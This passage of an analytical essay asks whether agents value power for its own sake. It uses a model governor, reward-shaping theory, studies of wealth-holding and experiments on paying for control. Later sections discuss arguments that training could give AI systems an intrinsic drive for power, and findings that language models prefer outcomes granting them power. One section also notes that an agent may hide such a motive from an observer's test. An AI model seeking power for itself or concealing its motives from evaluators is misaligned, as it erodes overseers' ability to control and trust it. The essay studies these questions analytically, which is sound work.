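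Petersen also considers whether such an agent would gradually start to behave as though its preferences were complete. A mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water might start walking towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. Petersen shows that when the agent meets options it had never thought of, its earlier choices may settle some of the gaps in its preferences but never all of them. These replies seem to answer the charge that the agent can be exploited, provided that it plans ahead.

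Incomplete preferences cause another problem in choices involving gambles. Suppose the governor can choose either a coin toss between A and C or a certain outcome D, with welfare of 40 and 2,000 officials. The toss gives the same average welfare and an average of 2,510 officials, so it scores higher at every weight in her range, and she prefers it. Yet she has no preference between A and D, or between C and D, so whichever way the coin lands, she will not prefer the result to D.

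*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes a principle that forbids this: an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. The paper proves that this principle conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, finds a similar conflict between transitivity and the principle that an agent should not disprefer an option that never does worse. An agent with complete preferences doesn't face the first conflict, but the governor, who refuses to compare her values, has to give up either the 2023 paper's principle or independence, even if nobody can exploit her preferences to take her money.

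Her refusal to compare the two values also does little to protect the residents. She has no preference between A and C, so she can abandon the province for 5,000 officials without acting against her preferences. If she compared the two values and her power term had a ceiling of 30 points, she would always choose A.

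## When does such an agent use its power, and when does it hoard it?

The governor's three offers described whole outcomes, so it made no difference when she got her power or what she did with it. Over time she also has to decide whether to use it, and using power often depletes it. Once she has called in a favour from a legislator, she can't call it in again. An agent that enjoys having power therefore has a reason to leave it unused, even when using it would serve its other values.

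### A prize the agent can take only once

Suppose the governor has enough authority to push one land reform through the legislature, and doing so will use it all up. The reform is worth 1 to her if she passes it now. She also gets λ in each year that she starts with her authority unused, because she values being able to pass the reform. She discounts both by a factor of 0.9 per year. If she passes the reform now, she gets 1 + λ. If she never passes it, she gets λ + 0.9λ + 0.81λ + …, or 10λ. If λ is above 1/9, her best choice is never to pass it.

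She won't compromise by waiting a few years. Passing the reform after n years gives her

10λ + 0.9ⁿ × (1 − 9λ)

If λ is below 1/9, the bracket is positive and any delay leaves her worse off, so she reforms at once. If λ is above 1/9, the bracket is negative and she does better the longer she waits, so she never reforms. With λ at 0.10, she gets 1.10 by acting now and 1.00 by never acting. With λ at 0.12, she gets 1.12 by acting now and 1.20 by never acting, so a slightly stronger love of power is enough to make her give up reform entirely.

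The threshold for λ is (1 − γ)/γ, where γ is the discount factor, so patient agents hoard more readily. At γ = 0.5 the governor hoards only if λ is above 1, but at γ = 0.99 she hoards if it is above about 0.01. She gets the reform's value only once, but she enjoys keeping her power every year, and the later years count for more if she is patient. She still passes a reform if it is valuable enough. At γ = 0.9, she passes any reform worth more than 9λ.

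A colleague who values the authority only as a means to the reform acts at once, because the reform loses a tenth of its value with each year of delay. He waits only if waiting improves the reform. If it would become 20 per cent better each year for five years, he waits five years and then acts, which gives him 1.2⁵ × 0.9⁵ = 1.47 times the value of acting at once. If the improvement went on forever, he could fall into a trap that the philosopher John Pollock described with a bottle of wine that gets better every year. One more year always looks worthwhile, so he never passes the reform and gets nothing. He fails by his own standards, since any date would have been better than never. For the governor with λ at 0.2, never acting is the best plan, so she isn't procrastinating.

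The governor who values own-goal power doesn't hoard authority either, if λ + γ is below 1. Valuing own-goal power makes her more patient, but authority she will never use doesn't increase what she can expect to achieve.

An agent that might lose its power has less reason to hoard it. If the governor has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing her unspent authority, never acting is worth only 5.3λ, and she passes the reform at once unless λ is above 0.23. If her authority instead lasts for a fixed four-year term and λ is 0.2, she does best to wait until the fourth year, when it is about to expire and she gives up nothing by using it. Waiting is worth 1.42 in total, against 1.2 for acting now.

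### Having power and gaining it

Some people seem to enjoy rising more than being at the top. Suppose the governor values each gain in power and minds each loss equally. If Pₜ is her power in year t, her discounted gains minus her losses, from year 1 onwards, are

Σ γᵗ(Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗPₜ − γP₀

She can't change her starting power P₀, so only the first part affects her choices, and it rewards the level of her power with a weight of 1 − γ. This assumes that her power doesn't grow faster than discounting shrinks it. At γ = 0.9, valuing growth is the same as valuing the level a tenth as much. For example, if she gains a unit of power in year 3 and loses it in year 5, she scores 0.729 − 0.590 = 0.139. If she instead valued holding the unit at 0.1 a year, she would score 0.1 × (0.729 + 0.656), which is also 0.139.

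Researchers who train artificial agents have studied a closely related kind of reward. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. If the real reward comes only at the end of a long task, programmers often add smaller ones for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which added rewards leave the agent's best policy unchanged. They proved that a reward does so if it has the form

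γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Φ, called the *potential*, can be any function that assigns a number to each state, including a measure of the agent's power. The first year's reward is γΦ₁ − Φ₀, and the second year's discounted reward is γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁. The two terms in Φ₁ cancel, and so do the terms for every later year. If the potential has an upper and a lower limit, the discounted rewards add up to −Φ₀, whatever the agent does.

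Unlike a reward for net gains, this one includes a penalty for holding power. If the governor's power stays the same, she scores 0.9Φ − Φ = −0.1Φ each year, which exactly offsets the advantage of keeping it. The table shows what happens to the land reform when each kind of reward has a weight of 0.2.

| Added reward for power | Pass reform now | Pass it next year | Never pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
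| None | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Level of power | 1.2 | 1.28 | 2 |
| Gains minus losses | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Shaping reward | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Only the governor who values the level of her power hoards it. The governor who values net gains would also hoard it if her weight on them were above 10/9. The shaping reward lowers every total by the same 0.2, so it could not change her choice at any weight.

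In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) points out that the shaping reward lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so a policy that was nearly the best remains so. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may lead the agent to a worse policy.

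An agent with a shaping reward for power doesn't value power for its own sake in any way that affects its best choices. The reward acts more like an initial guess about where to find other rewards. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent without the reward learns in the same way if its initial estimates of how good its options are include the potentials. The governor's enjoyment of unspent authority is different, because no amount of experience would make her give it up.

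Rewarding gains without penalizing losses can lead an agent to make and undo the same gain repeatedly. Klassen cites an experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles near the starting point. In Klassen's simpler example, every step loses the agent 1 point, and every step towards the goal earns an extra 3. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point in total. With no discounting, the agent can collect more by repeating this forever than by reaching a goal worth 100 points.

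A governor with such a reward would give power away to regain it. Suppose she can hand her authority to a deputy one year and take it back the next, as often as she likes. If each recovery is worth 1 and she ignores the losses, alternating gives her 0.81 + 0.66 + 0.53 + …, or about 4.3, while keeping her authority gives her 0. If she counted the losses too, alternating would give her about −0.5. Her preferences can still be consistent, but she values regaining power, so she has to lose it first, much as someone who values overcoming resistance needs resistance to overcome.

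One could prevent this by rewarding the governor only for exceeding the most power she has ever held. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) extended the 1999 theorem to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. They proved that if such a potential never falls and has an upper limit, no learning algorithm can settle on behaviour that maximises the combined rewards at the expense of the real ones. The governor's record never falls, so it meets both conditions if power has a maximum. They also list empowerment among the rewards that programmers add to guide exploration, and think most such rewards are easy to convert to this form. After conversion, an empowerment reward could still guide an agent while it learned, without leaving it with a lasting reason to hoard power.

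### People who hold on to their money

The land reform was all or nothing, but an agent can often spend power a little at a time, as people do with money. The sociologist Max Weber described the spirit of capitalism as the continual pursuit of wealth for its own sake. Zou (1994), in *'The spirit of capitalism' and long-run growth*, turned this into a model by putting wealth directly into the utility function. Shi, Wang and Zou (2024), in *The spirit of capitalism, innovation and long-run growth*, use a version that, with slightly different symbols, is

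U = ∫ e^(−δt) × (ln c + λ ln k) dt

Here c is a person's spending at each moment, k is their wealth, δ is their rate of impatience and λ is the weight on wealth. If wealth earns a return of r, their best plan is to let spending grow at the rate

r − (δ − λc/k)

The love of wealth thus lowers their effective impatience by λc/k. If they live entirely on a constant return, the exact solution is that they spend a fraction δ/(1 + λ) of their wealth each year. This fraction is never zero, so even a strong love of wealth doesn't stop them from spending.

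Suppose two people each have wealth of 100, a return of 5 per cent and an impatience of 4 per cent. The first has no love of wealth, so she spends 4 this year and her spending grows by 1 per cent a year. The second has λ = 1, so she spends 2 this year and her spending grows by 3 per cent a year. After about 35 years, the second is spending more than the first. Hoarding can therefore eventually leave an agent more to spend on its other values, if wealth grows when left alone and spending on those values can be delayed. *Utility from Accumulation*, a theoretical paper on saving and giving, concludes that people who value holding wealth will tend to give away more than others in the long run. But they have a reason to leave the money in their wills, because giving it away sooner would end their enjoyment of holding it, and an agent that never dies would not have that occasion to give.

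Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, proposed a model in which wealth is a luxury. A person divides their lifetime resources between an amount c that they spend and an amount s that they keep. With the values Carroll chose for a worked example, their utility is

U = −1/c + ln(1 + s)

An extra dollar of spending is worth 1/c², which starts high but falls quickly as spending rises. An extra dollar of wealth is worth 1/(1 + s), which falls slowly as wealth rises.

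| Lifetime resources | Spends | Keeps | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 19 | 4 | 15 | 79% |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91% |
| 10,099 | 100 | 9,999 | 99% |

Someone with resources of 1 or less spends everything, just like a person with no love of wealth. As their resources grow, the share they keep approaches 100 per cent, although the amount they spend also keeps rising. If the governor values power in this way, she might use all her authority on clinics early in her career and only a small share of it once she dominates the province, but she would still do more for the residents than when she was weak. She always provides their first few gains because these are so valuable to her, whereas in a weighted sum the unlimited power term could outweigh her concern for them.

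Carroll wanted to explain why the richest 1 per cent of American households held far more wealth in surveys from 1983 to 1995 than the standard model predicted. In that model, people save for their own later spending or to protect against bad luck. The model still predicted too little wealth when Carroll assumed that people cared as much about the distant future as about the present. It also predicted that the rich would run down their wealth in old age, but the surveys showed no clear sign that they did. The average household headed by someone over 65 had about 55 per cent of its wealth in a form that pays an income for life, counting the value of its home. For the richest 1 per cent of these households, the figure was only 10 per cent.

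Rich people don't seem to save mainly for their children. Only 4 per cent of the richest households named an inheritance among their five main reasons for saving. About 23 per cent of rich elderly people with children said they had spent more than their income in the past year, compared with essentially none of those without children. The surveys included too few rich, childless elderly people to track how their wealth changed with age. Zou made a similar case in *The spirit of capitalism and savings behavior*, pointing out that households with and without children saved similarly.

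These findings count against the view that the rich save only for their own spending or their heirs'. They are weaker evidence that people value wealth for its own sake. Carroll admits that an economist can invent a utility function to fit any behaviour, so he also relies on what rich people have said about their motives. The shipping and railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt said that giving away surplus money meant giving away control. Carroll accepts that his equation fits people who want power, people who want status, people who treat money as a score and people who plan to endow a university. The last group wants money as a means, and some of the others might too. Vanderbilt, for example, may have wanted control for what he could do with it. Fear of an enormous medical bill could also explain why some rich people don't exchange their wealth for a lifelong income.

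Other economists use the same idea to explain how whole economies behave. In *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function*, Michaillat and Saez (2021) assume that households get utility from their wealth relative to the average, as well as from spending, because wealth brings status. A standard model predicts an implausibly deep collapse in output and implausibly strong effects from government spending when interest rates reach zero. Adding a strong enough desire for wealth removes both predictions. Wang and Zou (2025), in *Romer Meets Weber-Schumpeter*, fitted a growth model to American data and attributed more than half of the country's long-run growth to the spirit of capitalism. But their calculation assumes that people have this motive, so it doesn't test whether they do. The direction of the effect also depends on the model. In work by Koichi Futagami and Akihisa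 Shibata, cited by Shi and colleagues, the love of wealth may slow growth if people differ from one another.

### Does wanting power as a means leave more room for other aims?

Wentworth and Lorell argued in January 2025 that a goal pursued as a means comes with unstated limits, because the agent wants to reach it without spoiling the other steps in its plan. In their example, a person goes out to buy cocoa powder for a cake. If he gets the cocoa but wrecks the oven and breaks the eggs in his hurry, he has defeated the purpose of the trip. Someone whose final goal was cocoa would not have this reason to spare the oven.

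The argument also applies to power. Suppose a politician can win a legislator's support, and with it a majority, by giving up the clinic budget. If he wants the majority only to fund clinics, he will refuse, because it would then be useless to him. If he wants only the majority, he will accept.

The governor, however, values both welfare and her majority for their own sake. If losing the clinics would lower welfare by 3 points and she values the majority at 2, she refuses the deal too. An agent can therefore protect its other aims while wanting power as an end, as long as it also wants those aims as ends. But valuing power as an end weakens that protection. If she valued the majority at 4 points, she would accept the deal, whereas the colleague would never accept one that lowered expected welfare.

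Whether an agent stops wanting more of something depends on its final goal. The person baking the cake stops once he has enough cocoa, but someone who wants to bake as many cakes as possible may never have enough. Someone who wants cocoa for its own sake may always want more too, though the governor can stop wanting more power if her power term levels off.

A more serious limitation is that the baker protects only what he needs for the cake. He spares the oven, but the cake gives him no reason to spare his neighbour's hedge if the shortest way to the shop goes through it. Similarly, an AI system that wanted power only to make diamonds would protect its diamond factories but not the people living nearby. An agent that wants power only as a means can care about other steps towards the same end, but to care about anything beyond those steps, it has to value something besides that end.

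The limits also depend on good planning, since the baker has to foresee what could go wrong with the oven. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* disputes the claim that agents wanting resources as an end will always be much better at getting them, arguing that nearly all competent thought involves taking one step without ruining the later ones. If this is right, a capable agent loses little by observing the limits that Wentworth and Lorell describe. The same skill would make an agent that wanted power only as a means almost as good as the governor at acquiring it.

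Wentworth and Lorell hoped to use their idea to build an AI that treats even its highest goal as a means. It would act as though that goal served some further purpose, and avoid getting in the way of that purpose. But an agent that doesn't know what its resources are ultimately for has Kreps's reason to keep its options open. It might refuse to spend them on anything it couldn't undo, and if it never found out what they were for, it could hoard them as stubbornly as a governor with λ above 1/9.

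## How can one tell whether power is valued for its own sake?

A governor who does not use her authority for years may simply enjoy having it. She may also be waiting to make a reform that will work better later, or keeping her options open until she knows what she will need. Her behavior is the same in all three cases, and an observer can tell them apart only when her authority has no further use.

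### Taking away the uses of power

Let b be how much an agent expects some power to serve its other values, and let v be how much it values the power itself. The agent will give up anything it values at less than b + v to get the power. An observer who finds the most it will give up therefore learns only the total, and needs to know b to work out v.

In the election described earlier, campaigning gives the incumbent an 80 per cent chance of staying, and a bad rival would cut welfare from 10 to 5. The colleague who cares only about welfare would give up to 0.8 × 5 = 4 points to campaign. The governor, who also values office at 2 points, would give up to 0.8 × (5 + 2) = 5.6. But a colleague who cares only about welfare and expects the rival to cut it to 3 would also give up to 0.8 × (10 − 3) = 5.6. Someone watching the campaign therefore can't tell whether the incumbent values office itself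 or expects the rival to do more harm.

One way round this is to hold b fixed, by offering options that serve the agent's other values equally well but give it different amounts of power. Another is to make b zero, by supposing that the rival would govern equally well. The colleague will then give up nothing to stay, while the governor will give up as much as 1.6 points.

One can also test an agent when its power has no future use. Suppose the legislature has gone home for good and the incumbent has a month left with nothing to decide. A donor offers the residents a small gift if the incumbent leaves now. The colleague accepts a gift of any size. If the governor's 2 points for office are spread evenly over a four-year term, the month is worth about 0.04 points to her, so she refuses a gift worth 0.03 and accepts one worth 0.1. Varying the gift therefore shows both whether she values power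 for its own sake and how much weight she gives it. Rich people who keep their wealth into old age are close to this situation, but they may still fear a large medical bill.

None of these tests can detect whether an agent places a steady weight on own-goal power, because that weight only makes the agent more patient. The tests work for option power and for power over other people, which can vary while everything else the agent wants stays the same.

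Habit can make an agent seem to value power for its own sake. The agent may keep seeking power that no longer has a use, just as a shopper who has driven to the same supermarket every week for years may set off again after hearing that it has closed. The observer should therefore point out that the power has no use and let the agent choose again.

| Why the official wants office | Pays while office helps the residents | Pays when it no longer helps | Still pays after someone points this out |
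|---|---|---|---|
| As a means | yes | no | no |
| As a means, partly from habit | yes | yes | no |
| For its own sake | yes | yes | yes |

An agent that knows about the test may also hide its motive. If voters would distrust the governor for refusing the donor's gift and deny her a second term, she will give up a month worth 0.04 to protect a term worth 2, so her love of power gives her a reason to look indifferent to it. The tests are most reliable when nothing the agent cares about depends on what the observer concludes.

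*Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) quotes another test, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed in 1938. Russell wrote that someone who wants power as a means starts with some other desire, whereas someone who wants it as an end picks whatever objective he is likely to achieve. For example, one politician enters public life to pass certain measures, and another adopts whichever programme will bring personal success. If clinics became unpopular, the second politician would start promising a stadium instead. But this test can miss an agent with several values. If dropping the clinics would reduce welfare by 3 points and the governor values office at 2 points, she keeps her programme and loses the election, even though she wants office for its own sake.

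### Paying to make the decision

Economists have run versions of these tests on people, using small sums of money. Bartling, Fehr and Herz held the benefit fixed in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). Each subject played a boss who could choose a project herself or leave the choice to an employee. She stated the minimum effort the employee would have to promise before she would hand over the decision. At that level of effort, she valued keeping the decision and giving it away equally.

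The researchers then turned both arrangements into plain lotteries, with the same payoffs and chances but no decision to make, and measured how much each subject valued them. A subject who cared only about money would have valued the two lotteries equally. Most subjects placed a higher value on the lottery that matched giving the decision away, which means they had been giving up some expected money to stay in charge.

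Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, found a similar sacrifice in an experiment with no boss or employee. Participants could bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. If they had wanted only money, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the decisions, judging by their own estimates of the chances. They actually did so in 64.9 per cent, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings for control.

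Neither result shows a desire for power over others. The boss may want to affect the employee's pay, or she may dislike having her own pay depend on the employee. The quiz concerns only control over one's own earnings. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, tried to separate three motives that these experiments do not distinguish. Under their definitions, a person has freedom when her own preferences determine what she gets, has power when her preferences determine what someone else gets, and faces interference when someone else's preferences determine what she gets.

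In the experiment, 244 students in Cologne played in pairs, and one student in each pair bid for the right to pick a card that set payoffs for both. Suppose the bidder's good card pays 85 points and the bad one 15. With the right to choose, the bidder gets 85 for certain. Without it, the other player picks whichever card suits him, so the bidder has an even chance of 85 or 15 and gets 50 on average. A bidder who is neutral about risk and cares only about points should therefore bid 35. The researchers measured each student's attitude to risk separately and allowed for it. On average, the right to choose was worth an extra amount equal to about 20 per cent of the difference between the two payoffs, which would be 14 points here.

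The bidder's choice of card also changed the other player's payoff in some rounds but not in others. Students bid about the same in both, so power over the other player seemed to add little. In another version, a winning bidder got the good payoff automatically and had nothing to choose. Winning kept the other player from interfering but gave the bidder no freedom or power, and students still bid for it. Depending on how the researchers set up the analysis, a dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77 per cent of the bidders.

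This is good evidence that much of what looks like a love of power is a wish to be left alone, but weaker evidence that people don't care about power over others. The bidders almost always picked the card that paid them best, so their effect on the other player was a by-product. Someone who enjoys deciding another person's fate might get little pleasure from affecting someone only in this way.

### Paying to decide what someone else gets

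In *Preferences for power* (2020), the economists Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman tested whether people would pay for power over someone else's earnings. They told 288 students at Pennsylvania State University that a student and a stranger would each get $12.30 unless the student paid for the right to set the stranger's earnings anywhere between $0 and $16.30. The price varied by round, up to $2. Students could not make money by taking the right, except in one round in which the researchers paid them 25 cents to take it.

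About 64 per cent of the students paid a positive price at least once. They might have done so for the stranger's sake, so the researchers added a second part. A student who had paid $1 and given the stranger $16.30, for example, now chose between the same result ($11.30 for herself and $16.30 for the stranger) and $12.30 for each. She should choose the same result again if she cares about the stranger's earnings, but keep her dollar if she had paid for the pleasure of deciding, because the dollar no longer buys her a decision. Students who had paid positive prices reversed 55 per cent of those choices.

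Pikulina and Tergiman then sorted the 178 students who had a clear maximum price in both parts. About 48 per cent wanted only money for themselves, and 27.5 per cent would pay for power but not for any particular result. Another 11.2 per cent would pay for a particular result but not for power, and 4.5 per cent would pay for both. Those who would pay only for power offered $1.08 on average.

Two variations suggest that these students wanted more than the amusement of picking a number. Hardly anyone paid for power alone when the recipient was a charity instead of a person, although the range of numbers was the same. Hardly anyone did so either when paying only made a computer draw the stranger's earnings at random. The students wanted to determine what a person got, not merely affect it. This may explain why Neri and Rommeswinkel found so little interest in an effect that came as a by-product.

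In *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg 2025), subjects chose how much power to buy. Suppose each dollar spent lets a subject raise or lower a partner's earnings by up to $3. A subject who wants to give the partner $3 needs to spend only $1. If she spends $2 and still gives $3, she has paid an extra dollar for options she doesn't use. Subjects often did this even though they learned nothing new between buying the options and choosing among them, so they seem to value option power itself.

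Subjects also played a version in which they controlled only their partner's points, which were worthless. Many spent as much real money on this as on controlling the partner's earnings. Gidseg also varied whether the partner learned about the subject's decision. This made no difference, so a wish for recognition doesn't seem to explain the spending. Some subjects may have paid to control the points just to have something to do, but this is less likely to explain why subjects bought options they didn't use, since a smaller purchase would also have given them a choice.

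Gomez-Martinez and Herz removed the instrumental benefit of power most directly. They recruited 1,800 people in six countries and first looked for two ways of dividing money between two strangers that each participant liked equally. One division gave each stranger 2,000 points. The other gave one stranger 3,000 points and the second an amount that a computer adjusted over ten rounds. If a participant was indifferent between 2,000 points each and a division of 3,000 and 1,500, for example, choosing between them herself would not get her a result she liked better.

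In the next part, the participant could make exactly that choice for two new strangers or leave it to a delegate. Deciding for herself sometimes cost her points and sometimes earned her points. Choices were private, so she could gain no status by deciding. The researchers could identify a pair of equally good divisions for 1,514 participants, whose responses fell into three groups:

| Attitude to making the choice | Share of participants | Average amount given up |
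|---|---|---|
| Would pay to make it | 41.4% | 8.2% of 2,000 points |
| Would pay nothing either way | 39.8% | none |
| Would pay to avoid it | 18.8% | 4.7% of 2,000 points |

If the researchers had misjudged someone's point of indifference, the choice would still have had some use. This was a real risk, because about a third of the participants made at least one inconsistent choice in the first part. But the average price people would pay was still 43.9 points among the 1,005 who were fully consistent, compared with 49.9 among all participants.

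The experiment shows that many people will pay to decide something when the result makes no difference to them. Those who paid gave up about 14 pence on average, but this does not show how strong the motive is when the stakes are large, or what a governor would give up for a province. Some may have paid for another reason, such as a dislike of leaving any decision to a stranger. Two in five participants seem to treat this kind of power purely as a means, and nearly one in five find it a burden.

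### Do people who value power care less about other things?

These experiments also bear on whether a love of power can exist alongside other values. Every participant who bought power gave up money they could have used for something else. In Pikulina and Tergiman's experiment, fewer students paid as the price rose, as one would expect if they were weighing power against other things, and only 8.3 per cent paid at every price.

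Other people's welfare is a harder case. Only eight students (4.5 per cent) would pay both for power and for the stranger's earnings. Students who paid for power alone gave the stranger $9.91 on average, less than the $12.30 the stranger would have had if they hadn't paid. Those who cared about the stranger's earnings gave $16.04. One might conclude that love of power drives out concern for others.

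Gidseg's results are more mixed. About 28 per cent of her subjects never lowered a partner's earnings when they bought power, and 10 per cent never raised them. The largest group, 37 per cent, both raised and lowered earnings at least once, and left their partners slightly better off overall. The remaining 24 per cent bought power at most once. The subjects who never lowered earnings would pay as much to control worthless points as to control earnings, so they seem to have enjoyed the power itself and used it generously.

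Gomez-Martinez and Herz found that participants who would pay more for power put less weight on equality between the strangers. These participants also thought better of strong leaders and army rule, and less well of democracy. Yet 84 per cent of all participants would accept a smaller total to make the division more equal. Since 41.4 per cent would pay for power and only 16 per cent had no such concern for equality, at least 25.4 per cent must have had both preferences, even though the two conflict on average. But their concern for equality may be weak, because it cost them nothing to express.

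Psychologists have found a similar pattern with questionnaires. In 1992, Shalom Schwartz proposed that people everywhere recognise ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. He defined power as status and control over people and resources, benevolence as concern for the people one is close to, and universalism as concern for everyone and for nature. Respondents rated how important various aims were as guiding principles in their lives.

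Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, with values that tend to go together next to each other and those that tend to conflict on opposite sides. Power is next to achievement and across from universalism and benevolence. In 2001, Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared how samples from more than fifty countries ranked the ten values. Benevolence usually came first and power last.

Schwartz's circle doesn't show that a person must choose between power and concern for others. Suppose the governor rates welfare 6 and power 5, and another official rates welfare 5 and power 6. The values are perfectly opposed across the two people, since the one who rates power higher rates welfare lower, but both officials value both highly. Schwartz held that people can't pursue opposed values in a single act but can pursue them through different acts, at different times and in different settings. For example,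 the governor might fight hard for office in an election year and open clinics for the rest of the term.

Some of the opposition also comes from the arithmetic. Certain people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of his or her scores. The ten adjusted scores then add up to zero. If the scores all vary equally, and σ² is the variance of each, the variance of their sum is

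10σ² + 90 × (average covariance) = 0

so the average correlation between two different values is −1/9, even if the values have nothing to do with one another. This can't explain why power is consistently opposed to universalism in particular, but it does mean that a slightly negative correlation is no evidence of conflict.

Schwartz's questionnaires also can't show whether people value power as a means or as an end. His power items included wealth and authority, which a person may rate highly because they are useful. People may also rate power low because they are reluctant to admit that they want it. The experiments avoid both problems because each subject has to pay, in private, for power that brings no other benefit.

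### Could training make an AI system want power for itself?

Mill thought that people come to love power because it has so often got them what they wanted. In 2024, Alex Turner, whose earlier work produced the POWER measure, made a similar argument about AI systems. Posting as turntrout, he reasoned in six steps:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and without supervision.
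2. The process of doing so will strengthen whatever behaviour completes tasks reliably, and the behaviour will carry over to new situations.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The system will complete those tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore strengthen its power-seeking again and again.
6. There is a decent chance that the parts of the system strengthened in this way will put gaining power for the AI's own sake first, and not only for the user's benefit.

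He concluded that there is a decent chance such a system will seek power for its own sake when it can, in addition to any power it seeks as a means.

The last step is the hardest to support. If power was useful in every training task, a system that wanted it as a means and a system that wanted it as an end would have behaved alike and earned the same rewards. The rewards therefore don't distinguish between the two motives, just as someone watching the governor's campaign can't tell which motive the governor has. Which one the system ends up with depends on how it generalises from those tasks, and the first five steps don't show how it will generalise.

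The sixth step also combines two distinctions, whom the power is for and whether it is valued for its own sake. An AI system could gather power for itself instead of its user, but only in order to make diamonds. The difference matters for predicting whether the system would stop gathering power once it had made enough diamonds, though someone worried about losing control of the system might not care about it.

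The writer Gwern objected that he could see no difference between Turner's proposal and ordinary instrumental power-seeking. Turner had predicted that AI agents would be easy to steer towards power, and that they would seek it in unfamiliar situations without any apparent larger plan. Gwern thought both predictions were already true, and that both were what one would expect from a flexible agent that has to cope with many kinds of task. Such an agent might set aside savings or buy spare computing power without being able to say what it was for. People take similar precautions when they buy insurance, as do programmers when they add checks to their code. These precautions usually turn out to be unnecessary, but agents that never take them are not very useful.

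Gwern added that every agent has to stop deliberating at some level and act. A muscle's movement serves the person's purposes even if one could say that the muscle "intrinsically desires" to contract on command. If some circuits inside an AI system seek power automatically, that may just be how the system carries out an instrumental strategy.

According to a reader who raised this with him, Turner replied that Gwern had reversed his point. By this account, the circuits are parts of the system, not agents with their own desires, and they make the system as a whole seek power without any larger plan that calls for it.

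Gwern is right that Turner's two predictions don't separate the motives, but the motives do lead to different behaviour once power is no longer useful. A prudent homeowner stops paying for fire insurance after selling the house, and a muscle stops contracting when its owner no longer wants to walk. One could convince an AI system that a task is its last, that spare computing power can't affect the result, and that buying it will use up part of the budget for something the system values. If the system buys the computing power anyway, insurance doesn't explain the purchase. Another reader suggested that training might leave a system with a bias towards seeking too much power, because the strategy had worked so often. That would be the habit in the middle row of the table above, and it should weaken after enough experience of tasks in which power is useless.

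### An ideal agent with a bonus for power

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a more formal case that an AI system could seek power for its own sake. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could describe, updates its beliefs about which one it is in, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it. A related agent, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own future actions instead of searching through every possible plan.

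Hayashi and Takahashi show that one term in a version of Self-AIXI's objective also appears in a formula for estimating empowerment. In simplified form, the formula is

estimated empowerment = I − D

I is the agent's actual empowerment. D measures how far the agent's prediction of its own actions is from the best policy, and is never negative. As the agent learns, D shrinks to zero and the estimate rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideal agent maximises empowerment and may seek power from an intrinsic drive as well as for reward.

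The conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. Reducing D makes the estimate more accurate, but it doesn't increase I. Suppose the governor can only open a clinic and has learned to predict that she will. Then D is 0, and her empowerment is also 0 because she has nothing to choose between. Another post might let her choose among eight projects, which would give her 3 bits of empowerment. Predicting perfectly in the first post gives her no reason to move to the second.

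They also give an example that doesn't depend on the formula. An agent must choose between a region where it has many possible actions and one where it has few, and both offer the same short-term reward. They argue that an agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, whereas one that values empowerment prefers the region with more control because it offers a better chance of discovering valuable strategies later. But that is a reason to want control as a means, and a patient agent that cared only about reward would prefer the same region. The example would show whether an agent values power for its own sake only if both regions also offered the same long-term reward and the agent knew it.

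Hayashi and Takahashi also argue that their agent eventually earns as much reward as AIXI does. The added term fades as the agent learns, and designers can reduce the term's weight so that reward dominates. Like a shaping reward, such a bonus would not leave the agent with a lasting desire for power, but it might still make the agent seek more control than it needs while learning. The paper is purely theoretical.

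### Asking language models what they prefer

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave language models many choices between two outcomes, each described in a sentence, and calculated the utility function that best fitted the answers. They allowed for some randomness, since a model may not answer the same question the same way each time. The larger models had more consistent preferences, and a single utility function described those preferences better.

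The researchers also rated how much power each outcome would give the model, and compared these ratings with the utilities. The models tended to prefer outcomes that gave them more power, except when that power involved coercing people. On the face of it, the models seem to value power modestly, alongside other things.

But the correlation can't show whether the models valued power as an end, because an outcome that brings money or influence is useful for almost anything. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models valued intermediate steps in line with the results those steps were likely to lead to, and larger models came closer to doing so. One could make the same comparison for power. Suppose a model gives control of a data centre a utility of 5, and the things it expects to achieve with the data centre have an expected utility of 4.2. The remaining 0.8 is a candidate for v, the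 value of the power itself, if the list of expected uses is complete.

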